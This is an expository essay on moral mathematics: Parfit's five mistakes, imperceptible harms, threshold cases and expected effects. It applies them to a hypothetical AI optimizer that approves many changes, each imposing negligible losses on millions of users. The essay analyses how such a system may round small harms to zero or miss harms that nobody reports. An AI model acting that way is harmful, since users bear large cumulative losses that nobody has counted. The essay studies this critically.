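# Should an AI Discount Individuals Whose Marginal Contribution Is Negligible?

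## Three ways a person's contribution can be negligible

Some acts have effects that seem negligible for each person but are large in total. Moral philosophers have argued about such acts since at least the 1970s, usually using voting, pollution and charity as examples. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence (AI) because one system can affect millions of people at once, and its design has to determine how it weighs effects on different people. It may matter a great deal whether the system treats a tiny effect, a tiny share or a tiny chance as zero.

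Suppose an AI runs an online service with 10 million users, and over some period it approves 1,000 changes to the service. Each change reduces every user's welfare by 0.001 of a unit, where losing a whole unit is a serious loss, say a month's wages. A user would probably not bother to complain about any one change. But each change reduces the users' total welfare by 10,000 units (10 million × 0.001), as much as if 10,000 people had each suffered a serious loss. After all 1,000 changes, every user has lost a full unit, and the total loss is 10 million units. This assumes that the small losses simply add up, so that the last change harms a user as much as the first, which is often not true of real losses.

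### Basic terms

An *optimizer* is a system that searches among options for the one that scores highest on some measure, called its *objective*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) also requires the system to represent the objective explicitly inside itself. Something can work well without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, holds water well, but the person who designed it did the searching. The learning algorithms that train neural networks are optimizers, but a trained network is one only if it runs a search of its own. The AI in the example is an optimizer if it picks changes by comparing their scores on an objective such as revenue.

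*Aggregation* means combining effects on different people into one overall assessment. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it (getting it to act as people want) becomes a problem of social choice, or how to reconcile and combine people's differing preferences. It adds that the standard way of aligning frontier models, training them on human feedback, largely sidesteps this problem. Such training still aggregates in some way, whether or not anyone chose the method.

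*Quantifying Harm* (2022) calls adding up the harm to each individual the most straightforward approach, but notes a consequence that many people dislike. If a moderate headache counts as any harm at all, some number of headaches must add up to more harm than one premature death. The figure of 10,000 units per change comes from adding harm across people, so anyone who rejects such addition will dispute it. Even without that addition, each user still ends up a full unit worse off.

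The *marginal contribution* of a person or act is the change in a total or outcome from adding or removing that person or act while holding all else fixed. The *average effect* of a set of acts is their total effect divided by the number of acts. The two are equal for the 1,000 changes, since one more change causes a loss of 10,000 units, and the total loss of 10 million units divided by 1,000 changes is also 10,000.

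A person's average and marginal contributions can differ greatly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two rescues of a hundred miners from rising water, where it takes four people on a platform to lift the miners out. In one version, a fifth person joins. The average effect is twenty lives per rescuer, but the fifth person's marginal contribution is zero, and that person could have saved ten others elsewhere. In the other version, only four people are available. The average is twenty-five lives, but each rescuer's marginal contribution is all hundred, since the lift fails if any one of them leaves. A rescuer who went by the average would leave to save fifty people elsewhere, and fifty more people would die than if that rescuer had stayed.

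Some cases fall in between. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) noted that each extra act may do a little less than the one before, or may do nothing once enough people have acted. An average of 0.001 per change therefore doesn't by itself show how much loss the next change will cause.

### Three senses of "negligible"

A person's contribution can be negligible as a share of a total. One user in 10 million makes up a ten-millionth of the population, however much is at stake for that user. Suppose a change harms one user by a full unit and doesn't affect the others. The average harm is 0.0000001 of a unit, which appears as zero in a report rounded to three decimal places. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whose 1975 article preceded Parfit's work, called the mistake of treating such a harm as insignificant a "size illusion". Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021),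 a set of course notes on Glover's article, illustrates it with famine relief. One donor usually makes no significant difference to the famine. People then conclude that the donor makes no significant difference to anyone, which is false if the gift saves one life.

**A small effect on each person.** In the original example, every user certainly loses 0.001 of a unit. The effect on each user really is small, and the mistake is to overlook how many users and how many changes there are. An effect too small for the person to notice is called an *imperceptible effect*, as in Parfit's best-known cases, where donors each add a drop to many thirsty men's water and torturers each add an unnoticeable amount to many victims' pain.

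**A small chance of affecting anyone.** Suppose instead that each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making every user lose a full unit, and otherwise has no effect. Nearly every change is then harmless, but if the risks are independent, 1,000 such changes have about a 63% chance of causing that loss at least once. The case is different if each user separately runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a unit. Each person's risk is still small, but a single change will almost certainly harm about 10,000 people, though nobody can name them beforehand.

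In *Correspondence*, a two-page note, Parfit (1981) accepted that a large number of people can make up for either a small effect or a small chance, but he called the two points "intuitively, very different". One can plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit at all, and although Parfit thought this mistaken, he thought an argument was needed to reject it. The claim that a tiny chance is no chance at all lacks that plausibility, so a successful defence of ignoring unnoticeable harms would not justify ignoring remote risks.

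The main arguments in the field fall roughly into these three categories. Those about small effects concern whether an unnoticeable harm is a harm, and whether many minor losses can ever outweigh one grave loss. Those about small chances concern voting, outcomes that change only when enough people act, and whether a rational agent may disregard remote possibilities. Those about small shares concern objectives that give each additional person less weight than the one before, and harms in which many agents each play a small part. Two arguments about AI apply to more than one category. One is that a single system repeats the same choice for millions of people, which multiplies both small effects and small chances. The other is that a search for high scores tends to favour options whose harms the objective leaves out, whatever the reason for the omission.

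### Three senses of "discount"

The word "discount" is ambiguous too, and people who disagree about whether an AI may discount someone are sometimes talking about different things.

Calling a contribution negligible can mean *rounding it to zero*, treating a small effect or small probability as if it were none. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, uses the word this way for the strategy of ignoring sufficiently improbable possibilities. A moral theory that forbids certain acts absolutely has trouble guiding anyone under risk, since almost any act carries some chance of breaking the rule. Ignoring very small chances removes that trouble. But rounding gives the wrong total when many small effects are added together. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, remarked that "No number of zeroes could amount to one" about the view that pains below some threshold have no moral significance.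 An AI that rounds each loss of 0.001 to zero before adding will report a total of zero after 1,000 changes, when the actual loss is 1.

It can also mean *giving less weight*: the system counts each user's loss, but at half its size, for instance.

"Negligible" can also mean *counting fully but being outweighed*. The system counts every loss at its full size, but the losses on the other side add up to more. In a 1978 article, Parfit defended this treatment of the losing party against the philosopher John Taurek, who had denied that saving five strangers rather than one reflects equal concern for each. Parfit replied, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He accepted that having one's claim outweighed is in some way unfair, a kind of natural bad luck, but thought tossing a coin would only move the bad luck to someone else.

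We may not be able to tell from a single decision which of these is happening. Suppose a change brings 12,000 units of benefit to people outside the service, however many users it has.

| How the system treats each loss of 0.001 | Loss it counts with 10 million users | Number of users above which it rejects the change |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it fully | 10,000 units | 12 million |
| Gives it half weight | 5,000 units | 24 million |
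| Rounds it to zero | 0 units | None; it always approves |

With 10 million users, all three methods approve the change. Their results differ only when there are more users, so an auditor would have to vary that number to find out which method a system uses. Only rounding to zero and giving less weight count a person's loss at less than its full size. If the system counted a user's loss in full and still approved the change, the user may still object to adding up effects across people, but cannot truthfully complain that the system ignored the loss.

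### Parfit's five mistakes

Much of the modern debate starts from "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit's target was the common belief that where very many people are involved, no single altruistic choice makes any difference. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the reasoning behind it the inefficacy argument: one drive in a petrol car makes no difference to the climate, so the climate gives nobody a reason not to go for a drive. It is an awkward argument for consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone make acts right or wrong, because, as Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains, such acts seem wrong precisely on account of their joint results. The five mistakes, in the order in which Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, also lists them, are these:

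1. The share-of-the-total view credits each member of a group with an equal part of what the group produces, as if each of five people who rescue a hundred miners had saved twenty.
2. Ignoring the effects of sets of acts means judging an act only by what it does on its own, so that when two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, neither has done wrong.
3. Ignoring small chances means treating a remote possibility as none, as a nuclear engineer would who gave no thought to a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.
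4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people is the mistake of a commuter who drives to save some time, delays a thousand others by two seconds each, and thinks the delays too trivial to matter.
5. Ignoring imperceptible effects means holding that what an act does to other people can never make it wrong so long as nobody affected could notice the change.

Parfit himself later rejected part of this list. In the 1988 draft he withdrew the charge about sets of acts, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now believed that two people can act wrongly together even if neither does so individually, and that a person deciding what to do need only ask what their own act can be expected to bring about. He still insisted that small and imperceptible effects count. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes a continuing disagreement over the withdrawn charge. Jackson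 argues that consequentialists have no such mistake to avoid, while Eggleston defends the original charge.

McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, argues that equal totals of tiny harms need not be equally wrong, because it is worse to add a small pain to someone's agony than to inflict the same pain on someone who is not otherwise suffering. This matters for the 1,000 changes because they all affect the same users. If each had affected a different 10 million people, the total would have been the same, but nobody would have lost more than 0.001 of a unit.

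### Two claims about AI

Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where no one can do great harm without affecting some particular person badly enough to give that person a complaint. The AI in the example can do great harm while giving each user little to complain about on any one occasion. Whether this should worry anyone depends on two claims. The moral claim is that an AI acts wrongly when it rounds people's small losses, shares or risks to zero, or gives them less weight. The empirical claim is that powerful optimizers are prone to do this as a typical failure, not just an occasional bug. Either claim could be true without the other. If it is sometimes reasonable to disregard a remote chance, a system that disregards it has not failed. And even if discounting people is always wrong, optimizers might still do it less than human officials do.

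We have some reason to doubt that powerful optimizers are prone to discount people. A computer can easily multiply 0.001 by 10 million, which people, in a sense, find hard. Parfit observed that natural emotions such as fear and sympathy become unreliable with very small and very large numbers, and that people have to correct them by reasoning. An optimizer whose objective includes the full sum of losses doesn't need this correction, and a more powerful search does not remove a term from the objective. If powerful optimizers do tend to discount people, the explanation probably lies in their objectives: which effects designers measure, how the objective combines them, and what a system learns in training.

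*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that focusing on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents risks overlooking less visible harms that build up through widespread daily use of AI. It proposes mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. The paper describes neglect by people who study AI risk rather than by an AI, but the two are connected because a harm that nobody measures is unlikely to be included in an AI's objective.

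## Effects too small for anyone to notice

Designers may leave an effect out of an AI's objective because nobody can feel it, and many people would think that reasonable. A user who can't notice any difference after a service changes seems to have nothing to complain about. Whether that is right depends partly on a question about pain that philosophers have mostly discussed through two cases from *Reasons and Persons*.

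In Parfit's Drops of Water example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will take it to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but if everyone contributes, each man gets a whole pint. If unnoticeable benefits count for nothing, none of the thousand people has any reason to pour in a pint, which Parfit thought was clearly wrong.

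Parfit's Harmless Torturers case has the same structure, but the small effects are harms. In his "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim doesn't notice any single turn but ends up in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim still receives a thousand turns and each torturer still causes a thousand turns, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. In McMahan's restatement, the agony lasts eight hours under either method.

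Parfit's 1988 draft adds a case called the Harmless Polluters, because people have reasons to blame torturers that don't depend on the effects of their acts. In a city like Los Angeles, many drivers each fail to repair the purifier on their exhaust. Many people suffer as a result, though no single driver makes a perceptible difference.

Parfit held that the torturers act just as wrongly under the new method as under the old. He used the term Glover Pair, after Jonathan Glover, for two cases like these that have the same total effects by different routes. The victims end up with the same pain in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by objecting to how the burdens fall on different people. He allowed that the torturers of the Bad Old Days might deserve more blame, because it may take more brutality to concentrate harm on one person. He advised anyone whose act has small effects on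 many people to imagine it having the same total effect on one person. A driver, for example, might find it hard to make a single neighbour bear the effects of a whole year's exhaust.

### The torturer's nephew

There are two ways to explain why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly. Perhaps pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, in which case each torturer adds a little to the pain of each of a thousand people, which is a lot in total. Or perhaps each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that inflicts agony, even if no member makes a difference. By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about the effects of groups and preferred to rely on the effects of single acts.

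One case seems to count against him. While the torturers are on holiday and nobody else will press the button, one of them offers his nephew a turn. The nephew's press will raise each victim's painful stimulus by an amount too small to notice, just as a press does on a working day. Many people say that the nephew does nothing wrong. If they are right, then since the effects are the same, they can't be what makes a press wrong on a working day, and only the explanation about groups is left.

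Parfit thought the nephew does act wrongly. Suppose the machines are already half primed, as they would be on a working day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. The uncle says that nobody else has been in and that lightning caused a short circuit. The nephew acts alone if this is true, and together with other torturers if it is a lie. The victims suffer the same in both cases, and Parfit thought the moral objection must be the same too. Likewise, a person deciding whether to add a pint to the cart does not need to know whether the water already there came from other people or from a rain gutter.

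*Reasons and Persons* describes a similar case, the Single Torturer, in which someone adds tiny shocks to pain that has natural causes. McMahan points out that Parfit revised his discussion of the case between printings. In 1984 Parfit conceded that many people see nothing wrong in the act, so he recommended the explanation about groups as less controversial. In the later reprint he asked how it could matter whether the torturer produces bad effects "jointly with other agents, or with Nature". McMahan agrees with the later Parfit and applies the same reasoning to a torturer who adds one shock to the pain of 999 insect bites.

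The lightning argument shows only that a press is as bad with lightning as with other torturers, which is less than Parfit wanted. Someone who thinks that unnoticed pain isn't pain can accept this and conclude that both presses are harmless. However, the intuition that the nephew does no harm may come from picturing an idle machine, where the first shock might do nothing. The 501st shock could be different. In the blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls it a fallacy to generalize from the first step in a series when that step isn't typical.

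### The argument that unnoticed pain is no pain

The case for ignoring such effects looks like this:

1. If an act affects people only through their pain, it harms someone only if it makes that person's pain worse.
2. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so it gets worse only if it feels worse.
3. If a person can't tell two states apart, neither feels worse than the other.
4. No victim can tell the state with a given torturer's press from the state without it.
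5. So no single press harms anyone.

Kagan makes a good case for the second and third premises, although he rejects the conclusion. He imagines one victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. When 778 people have flipped their switches, the victim is in considerable pain. Kagan compares this with 777 switches and writes, "The two states feel the same." The extra switch increases the current, and the victim's neurons may fire faster, but it is hard to see why either should matter if the victim feels no more pain. If 1,000 switches are too few to make every step unnoticeable, the example can have a million.

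The machine's states can be numbered from 0 to 1,000 by how many switches are on. Suppose the victim can tell two states apart only if they differ by at least 20 switches. Then the victim can't tell state 0 from state 19, or state 19 from state 38, but can easily tell state 0 from state 38. A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Cannot be told apart from" is not transitive, unlike "the same height as". So a victim can go from comfort to agony in 1,000 steps without noticing any single step, although every stretch of 20 steps makes a noticeable difference.

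But "just as painful as" does seem to be transitive, like "the same height as". If state 1 is just as painful as state 0, state 2 just as painful as state 1, and so on, then agony is just as painful as comfort. Parfit applied this argument to the Drops of Water, and Shrader-Frechette (1987) sets out his version in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. A hundred pints are already in the cart, and the remaining 900 people add theirs one by one. If no pint makes a thirsty man's pain any less bad, he is in as much pain with a whole pint to drink as with a tenth of one. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say either that pain can change without the sufferer noticing or that "at least as bad as" isn't transitive for pains. Parfit said the former.

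Others keep the idea that only felt differences count. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that "is experienced as equally harmful as" isn't transitive, just as a person can fail to tell each patch of colour from the next in a series that runs from green to orange. On this view, all 1,000 steps can be unfelt and the agony at the end can still be real. This still leaves unexplained why pressing is wrong.

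### Does some step have to hurt?

Kagan denies that every state in such a chain could feel the same as the one before it. He imagines asking the victim in each state, "Are you in pain?" The answer is no in state 0 and yes in state 1,000, so at least one step changes it. Since the answer is a spontaneous report of how the victim feels, Kagan concludes that this step changes how the victim feels.

Kagan doesn't expect the victim's answer to switch suddenly from no to yes. At some step the victim may hesitate for the first time, or may report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. The victim may also miss a difference when comparing two neighbouring states, but find it by comparing both with a third. For example, state 67 may feel different from state 0 while state 66 doesn't. To rule out the effect of being in pain for longer, Kagan compares what the victim would say in each state at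 the same moment. If he is right, a torturer who doesn't know which steps hurt risks taking one of them. Kagan condemns pressing the button for that risk, as he condemns buying a chicken that probably won't change the shop's next order.

A difference between 10 in 100 and 11 in 100 is easy to miss. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 15,000 answers in each state to have an 80% chance of detecting it. There is some evidence that people pick up differences they seem unable to perceive. *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences* describes an experiment in which more than 400 adults glanced at two collections of dots and judged which had more. They did better than chance on every comparison, even the closest. But researchers have rarely tested this for other kinds of perception, and guessing slightly better than chance isn't the same as hurting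 more.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. According to Barnett's *No Free Lunch*, she finds two arguments in Kagan's reasoning and rejects both.

The direct argument leaves out the victim's answers. If no step made the pain worse, the pain would be no worse at the end than at the beginning. That is absurd, so some step must make it worse. This argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about words with blurred boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the example of a heap of wheat. One grain isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so it seems that there are no heaps. Few people would take this as an easy proof that heaps begin at some exact number of grains. Nefsky complains that Kagan presents a sorites argument "as though it were a simple reductio proof" that there are no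 vague boundaries.

The argument from behaviour relies on the victim's answers, which must change at some step. But Nefsky sees no reason to assume that every change in what the victim says reflects a change in what the victim feels. Spiekermann agrees, and gives an example. At one step the victim says that the sensation is the same as at the step before, and that it isn't really pain. At the next step the victim again says that the sensation is the same, but now calls it pain. Neither answer has to be a mistake. Spiekermann thinks Kagan meant to discuss the victim's experience but ended up discussing the victim's reports of it.

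Nefsky argues in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, and she doesn't mean to excuse the torturers.

### Vague words and vague facts

In the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell accuses Nefsky of mistaking vague words for vague facts. In one of Nefsky's examples, each angler in a village takes one fish too many. She suggests that there may be no exact point at which the fish population stops having a healthy ability to replenish itself. Chappell answers that each fish has a definite number of offspring, so taking fish makes the population's prospects gradually worse, and only the point at which people stop calling it "healthy" is vague. Chappell thinks pain is also a matter of degree.

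Nefsky and Chappell also disagree about a machine that displays only whole kilovolts while somebody raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is close to one kilovolt, a mechanical or environmental factor could change the display at any moment. Nefsky infers that we can't say the display would have stayed the same without the last billionth of a volt. Chappell accepts this about the last increment, but replies that given the exact conditions at that moment, there was some lowest voltage at which the display would change, so some increment, perhaps an earlier one, was necessary. The same reasoning would apply to a victim whose answer changes because of a passing distraction.

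A commenter on the post, Doug, objected that some things that matter really are vague. If two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water and one gets an extra drop, it is hard to believe that this is even slightly unfair. Rough equality seems to be enough. Chappell granted that fairness was a more compelling example, though perhaps every drop makes the division very slightly less fair. The reply about pain is stronger. Someone could be so bad at introspection, or at remembering sensations, that even a large increase in pain wouldn't change what they report, but they would still be in more pain. This is a counterexample to the third premise, that what a person can't tell apart feels equally bad.

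Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply that there is a threshold somewhere in every case of this kind. These theories include the view that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know, and supervaluationism, on which a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. So Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false. However, the threshold may be one that nobody can perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumed about pain, crossing it may do no harm that counts. Gunnemyr also doubts that a victim can always detect the difference between two states by comparing each with a third.

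Spiekermann would condemn the torturers without any such threshold. Suppose the victim always notices two extra presses and never notices one. Each press then belongs to many pairs that together make a felt difference. On his proposal, pressing is wrong if there is some chance that the other press in such a pair will happen and some chance that it won't. He admits that this requires a non-standard idea of an act's consequences. It also means that if 999 torturers have already pressed, the last may press too, because no undecided press is left for the last one to combine with. Spiekermann finds this intuitive, and he also thinks that a man who pours a pint into a huge flood does nothing wrong. But the proposal makes the wrongness of a press depend on whether other people are still free to choose, which Parfit's lightning example was meant to rule out. And a system that treated everything it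 had already done as fixed, and each new step as its last, could go from state 0 to state 1,000 while classing each step as permissible.

### Arguments from sharing water

Barnett tries to argue without relying on either vagueness or pain reports. He disputes the claim that one drop of water more or less can never change how much a thirsty person suffers, and he tests it by imagining water being moved between people.

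In one case, 10,000 thirsty travellers have only 5,000 pints of water, and nobody's canteen holds more than a pint. A pint is 10,000 drops. Suppose the travellers have found the division that relieves the most suffering. At least 5,000 of them must have some water. Suppose we then take one drop from each person who has any, which by assumption hurts nobody, and give the drops, at least half a pint in total, to someone who would benefit. This leaves less suffering than the best possible division, which is a contradiction. Barnett notes that someone who thinks suffering is imprecise by nature may avoid the contradiction by denying that any division is best.

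His second case doesn't need a best division. The 10,000 travellers stand on a staircase, where the canteen on step 1 contains one drop, the one on step 2 two drops, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller on step 1 suggests that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. Each of the others loses a drop, which supposedly makes no difference, and she gains 9,999, so the move should reduce total suffering. But there is still one person on each step, and if the travellers are all alike, nothing relevant has changed. After 10,000 such moves, each supposedly an improvement, everyone would be back where they started.

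Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, consider the reply that a group's suffering can increase even if no member's does, just as a committee might become more confused when one member grows more confident of an eccentric view. They answer with a case involving two people, in which 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects anyone's suffering.

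| Division | Dee's water | Ed's water |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 drops | 500 drops |
| Second | 600 drops | 401 drops |
| Third | 501 drops | 501 drops |

In the second division, Dee has 100 more drops than in the first and suffers less, while Ed has 99 fewer and suffers no more. In the third, Ed gains 100 drops and Dee loses 99, so suffering falls again. Yet Dee and Ed each end up with just one drop more than they started with, which was assumed not to reduce suffering. The only ways to avoid the contradiction are to deny that "contains less suffering than" is transitive, or to say that the suffering at 500 drops and at 501 drops is incomparable. Carlson and colleagues find the second option implausible because the two amounts differ in only one respect.

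These arguments seem stronger than Kagan's. They suggest that equality of suffering is transitive but indistinguishability isn't, and that the two therefore can't be the same. But they establish only that some drops make a difference, not that every drop does.

### Losses that nobody has to feel

The dispute over unfelt pain matters less in practice than its length suggests, because most harms aren't just pains. Shrader-Frechette argued in 1987 that Parfit had simplified the problem by choosing odd cases, treating pain as the model for all harm, and asking only whether an act causes harm, not whether it raises the risk of harm. She also doubted that his appeal to transitivity was clear, because if people can be wrong about their own pain, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains.

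Her alternative was to count an increase in risk as a harm, as scientists do when they relate a dose to a response. By the official estimate she cites, one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers. If 5,000 people each receive one rad, none of them will feel anything, but one can be expected to get cancer. This approach works well for radiation and chemicals. Applied to the torture machine, it means that an unfelt jolt harms the victim by bringing him closer to the point where another jolt will hurt. It explains less well why the last jolt of the day is a harm, since no more jolts will follow.

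Some of Parfit's own cases avoid the problem. In his Fisherman's Dilemma, each person costs each of the others a trivial amount of money, and in his Commuters Dilemma, each wastes a trivial amount of everyone else's time. He remarked that what he said about imperceptible pains would be less controversial if applied to these cases. The commuter from Parfit's list of mistakes delays a thousand others by two seconds each, which is just over 33 minutes in total. Suppose driving saves each commuter 10 minutes. If all of them drive, each gains 10 minutes and loses 33, whether or not anyone can feel a two-second delay.

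The same goes if each of the online service's 1,000 changes takes a cent from every user. Each cent is gone whether or not anyone notices, and every user ends up $10 poorer. One may still ask whether losing a cent makes anyone's life worse, or whether the harm comes only when somebody can't afford something.

### Systems that rely on reports

Suppose the AI that runs the service learns about harm only by asking users, after each change, whether they feel worse than they did just before it. Each change makes the service slightly more tiring to use, in a step as small as those of the torture machine. After each of 1,000 changes, all the users truthfully answer no. The AI records every change as harmless, even though together the changes have exhausted the users.

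To get a better record, the AI should ask users how tired they are now and compare their answers with those from before the first change, since Spiekermann's victim can truthfully say both "it feels the same as before" and "it hurts". It could also leave some users on the original service for comparison. With 5 million people in each group, a rise from 10% to 10.1% in the share who report feeling tired would be clearly distinguishable from chance, though no individual could say what had changed. A large system can therefore detect many effects that the people affected cannot perceive, so their inability to notice an effect is a poor reason for the system to treat it as zero.

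Complaints are worse evidence than survey answers because they arrive late and suggest the wrong cause. If users start complaining after change 600, an engineer will suspect change 600. But undoing it makes no difference that users can notice, since they can't tell how they felt after change 599 from how they feel now. Each of the 599 earlier changes may have done just as much harm without drawing complaints.

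Some harms never lead to a successful complaint. Shrader-Frechette reports that the nuclear tests of 1951–62 exposed about 400,000 American servicemen to fallout. Thousands of servicemen or their survivors later claimed that radiation had caused injuries and deaths. Courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed for perceptible damage had taken place.

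For harms like these, the AI would have to measure the cause directly. Spiekermann imagines the torture victims watching a voltmeter, which shows each increase they can't feel. The equivalent for an online service would be a running total of the minutes or money each user has lost, or the risk they have been exposed to. But volts and minutes aren't amounts of harm, as Spiekermann also points out, so somebody would still have to decide how bad each additional volt or minute is.

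## Thresholds, expected effects and very small chances

In *threshold cases*, the outcome changes only when the number of acts reaches a certain level. A shop orders another crate of 25 chickens only after selling enough of the last one, and a candidate wins an election only with enough votes. Most single acts therefore change nothing, while a few change a great deal. Kagan calls these triggering cases and thinks that perhaps most collective harms are of this kind. The dispute over unnoticed pain hardly matters here, since the difference between 25 more dead chickens and none is easy to notice. But each buyer has only a small chance of making that difference.

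### A crate of 25 chickens

In Kagan's example, a butcher buys chickens in crates of 25. It makes no difference to him whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23, but once he has sold 25 he orders another crate, and a factory farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who has no idea how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order and a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing. The *expected effect* of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. For one purchase it is

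(1/25 × 25 deaths) + (24/25 × 0 deaths) = 1 death.

Buying one chicken is therefore as bad, in expectation, as having one killed to order. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal, so he concludes that consequentialists should condemn the purchase.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected number of deaths per chicken bought. If the butcher orders 100 chickens at a time, each customer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 deaths. Kagan admits he doesn't know the real number, but a butcher who wants to avoid both shortages and waste must order about as many chickens as he sells. Chappell discusses the argument in the blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) and calls such effects "chunky impacts".

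Kagan shows that whether a customer's purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Suppose the butcher orders one crate for every 25 chickens sold, and 67 people buy a chicken one day, so he orders two crates. Even the 50th customer made no difference, because without that purchase the next customer would have been the 50th. But if exactly 150 people buy a chicken, all of them make a difference, because the butcher would have ordered five crates instead of six if any one of them had stayed away.

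On the day with 150 sales, the marginal contributions add up to 3,750 chickens (150 × 25), although the butcher orders only 150. On the day with 67 sales, they add up to zero, although he orders 50. The marginal contributions add up to the number ordered only on average, over many days with different numbers of sales.

Kagan also considers a customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today and that the butcher orders at multiples of 25. His purchase would bring the total to 67, which triggers no new order, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that consequentialists then have no objection to it, unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. His argument therefore depends on the customer's ignorance, and much of the later debate is about how much real customers know.

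### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any number of people and any pattern of harm. Let H(k) be the total harm when exactly k people act, and let P(k) be the agent's probability that exactly k *other* people will act. If the agent joins them, the number of acts rises from k to k + 1, so

expected effect = the sum, over every possible k, of P(k) × [H(k + 1) − H(k)].

The part in square brackets is the marginal contribution of one more act when k others have acted. In a threshold case, it is zero for nearly every k and large for a few. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) uses a formula of this form and points out two assumptions behind it. The first is that only the number of acts matters, not who performs them. The second is that the number of people who act is unrelated to where the thresholds lie.

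Writers often compare the expected effect with the average effect. If there are N other people, the average effect when everyone acts is [H(N + 1) − H(0)] / (N + 1). The expected effect equals this average if every act adds the same amount of harm, because the number of others who act then makes no difference.

The expected effect also equals the average if the agent thinks every number of other actors from 0 to N is equally likely. Each P(k) is then 1/(N + 1), and the differences add up to [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(N + 1) − H(N)]. Everything cancels except H(N + 1) − H(0), and dividing this by N + 1 gives the average, wherever the thresholds are. Kagan's example works with a weaker assumption. Because the butcher orders at every multiple of 25, it is enough that the other customers' total is equally likely to leave any remainder from 0 to 24 when divided by 25.

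An agent's expected effect can be far above or far below the average effect, depending on how likely the agent is to be exactly at a threshold.

### One vote among a million

In 1981 Parfit used expected effects to answer writers who thought a utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances and so had no reason to vote. He used an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans, so a vote for the better candidate was worth casting if that candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gave up to vote. He warned in a footnote that such chances are hard to estimate, and that one shouldn't assume every pattern of votes is equally likely.

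A smaller election shows how much that warning matters. Suppose a million other people vote for one of two candidates, and the worse candidate wins a tie. One more vote for the better candidate then changes the result only if the others split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. Suppose also that the better candidate's victory is worth one unit of welfare to each of a million people.

If each of the other 1,000,000 voters votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(π × 1,000,000)), or 0.0008. If each instead votes for the better candidate with a known probability of 0.51, that chance is multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^500,000 and falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. The expected result is then 510,000 votes to 490,000, with a standard deviation of about 500 votes, so a tie would be 20 standard deviations from the expected result. If the probability is unknown and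 every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then every total from 0 to 1,000,000 is also equally likely, and the chance of a tie is one in 1,000,001.

| What the extra voter believes about each other voter | Chance of a tie | Expected effect of one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to vote either way | 0.0008 | 800 units |
| Votes for the better candidate with probability 0.51 | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁴ units |
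| Votes for the better candidate with an unknown probability, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 in a million | 1 unit |

The average effect is about 1 unit in every row, since the number of voters and the value of winning stay the same and only the voter's information changes.

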